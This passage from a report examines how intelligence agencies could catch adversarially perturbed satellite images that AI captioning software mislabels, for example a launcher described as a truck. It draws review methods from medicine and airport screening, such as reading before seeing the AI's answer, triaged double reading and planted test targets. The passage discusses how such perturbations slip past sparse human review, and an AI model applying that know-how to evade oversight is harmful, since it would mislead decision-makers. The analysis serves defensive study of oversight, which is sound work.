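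A false alarm is harder to catch when no analyst reviews the product before delivery. The first person who could reject it is the commander or official who receives it, and they may have neither the image nor the training to read it. A perturbation that hides a launcher has the same effect with or without analyst review, because nobody would have opened the image in either case.

The label addresses one of the failures in the ship episode, because a reader who knows that software wrote a report can ask for the source. But it doesn't show which of many products is wrong, and readers may stop noticing it when nearly every report that carries it is correct. Whitworth said that targeting, warning and navigation safety may need a person to double-check the model. The agency also accredits models, and had approved two by May 2025, but accreditation does not test how well people review a model's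 output.

### Review designs that researchers have tested

Most tests of review methods come from medicine, airport security and laboratories. These tests used ordinary errors, not computed perturbations, so they show how to make reviewers more attentive but not how many attacks reviewers would catch.

One way to reduce automation bias is to have people record their own answer before they see the software's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who first recorded their own reading were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so the method also loses some of the benefit of good advice. In a 2021 experiment with a different task, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before they accepted an AI suggestion reduced overreliance more than showing them explanations did. Participants disliked the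 most effective versions, so a busy unit might find ways around them.

For false descriptions, this would mean that an analyst looks at a picture and notes what it shows before reading the caption. That is too slow for every picture an agency collects, but not for those behind an important report. If a report relies on 300 captions, looking at every picture for ten seconds takes 50 minutes. If three of those pictures are altered, a random sample of 30 has only a 27 percent chance of including at least one of them.

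Another method is to have at least one person review every image and use software to set the number of reviewers. A Swedish trial with about 80,000 women tested this for breast cancer screening. One radiologist read the mammograms that the software rated low-risk, and two read the high-risk ones. According to the first results, published in 2023, this cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent and found slightly more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists.

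In this design, a perturbation that makes a target look harmless to the model defeats the second reading but not the analyst's first one. However, an analyst has to open every image. The 10,000 images in the example would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each, or a day's work for four people. An agency that collects millions of images could realistically do this only for a small set of important places.

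Supervisors can also insert images with known targets into the normal workload, as many airports do with fictional weapons in baggage scans. This keeps targets from becoming too rare and measures how many each screener misses. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and immediate feedback improved people's performance when they went back to searching for rare ones.

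An intelligence agency could do the same with altered pictures, including some of launchers that its own software describes as trucks. It would have to mark them reliably so that none ended up in a real report. The agency would learn how often its analysts open the source image and, when they do, how often they trust their own eyes over the caption.
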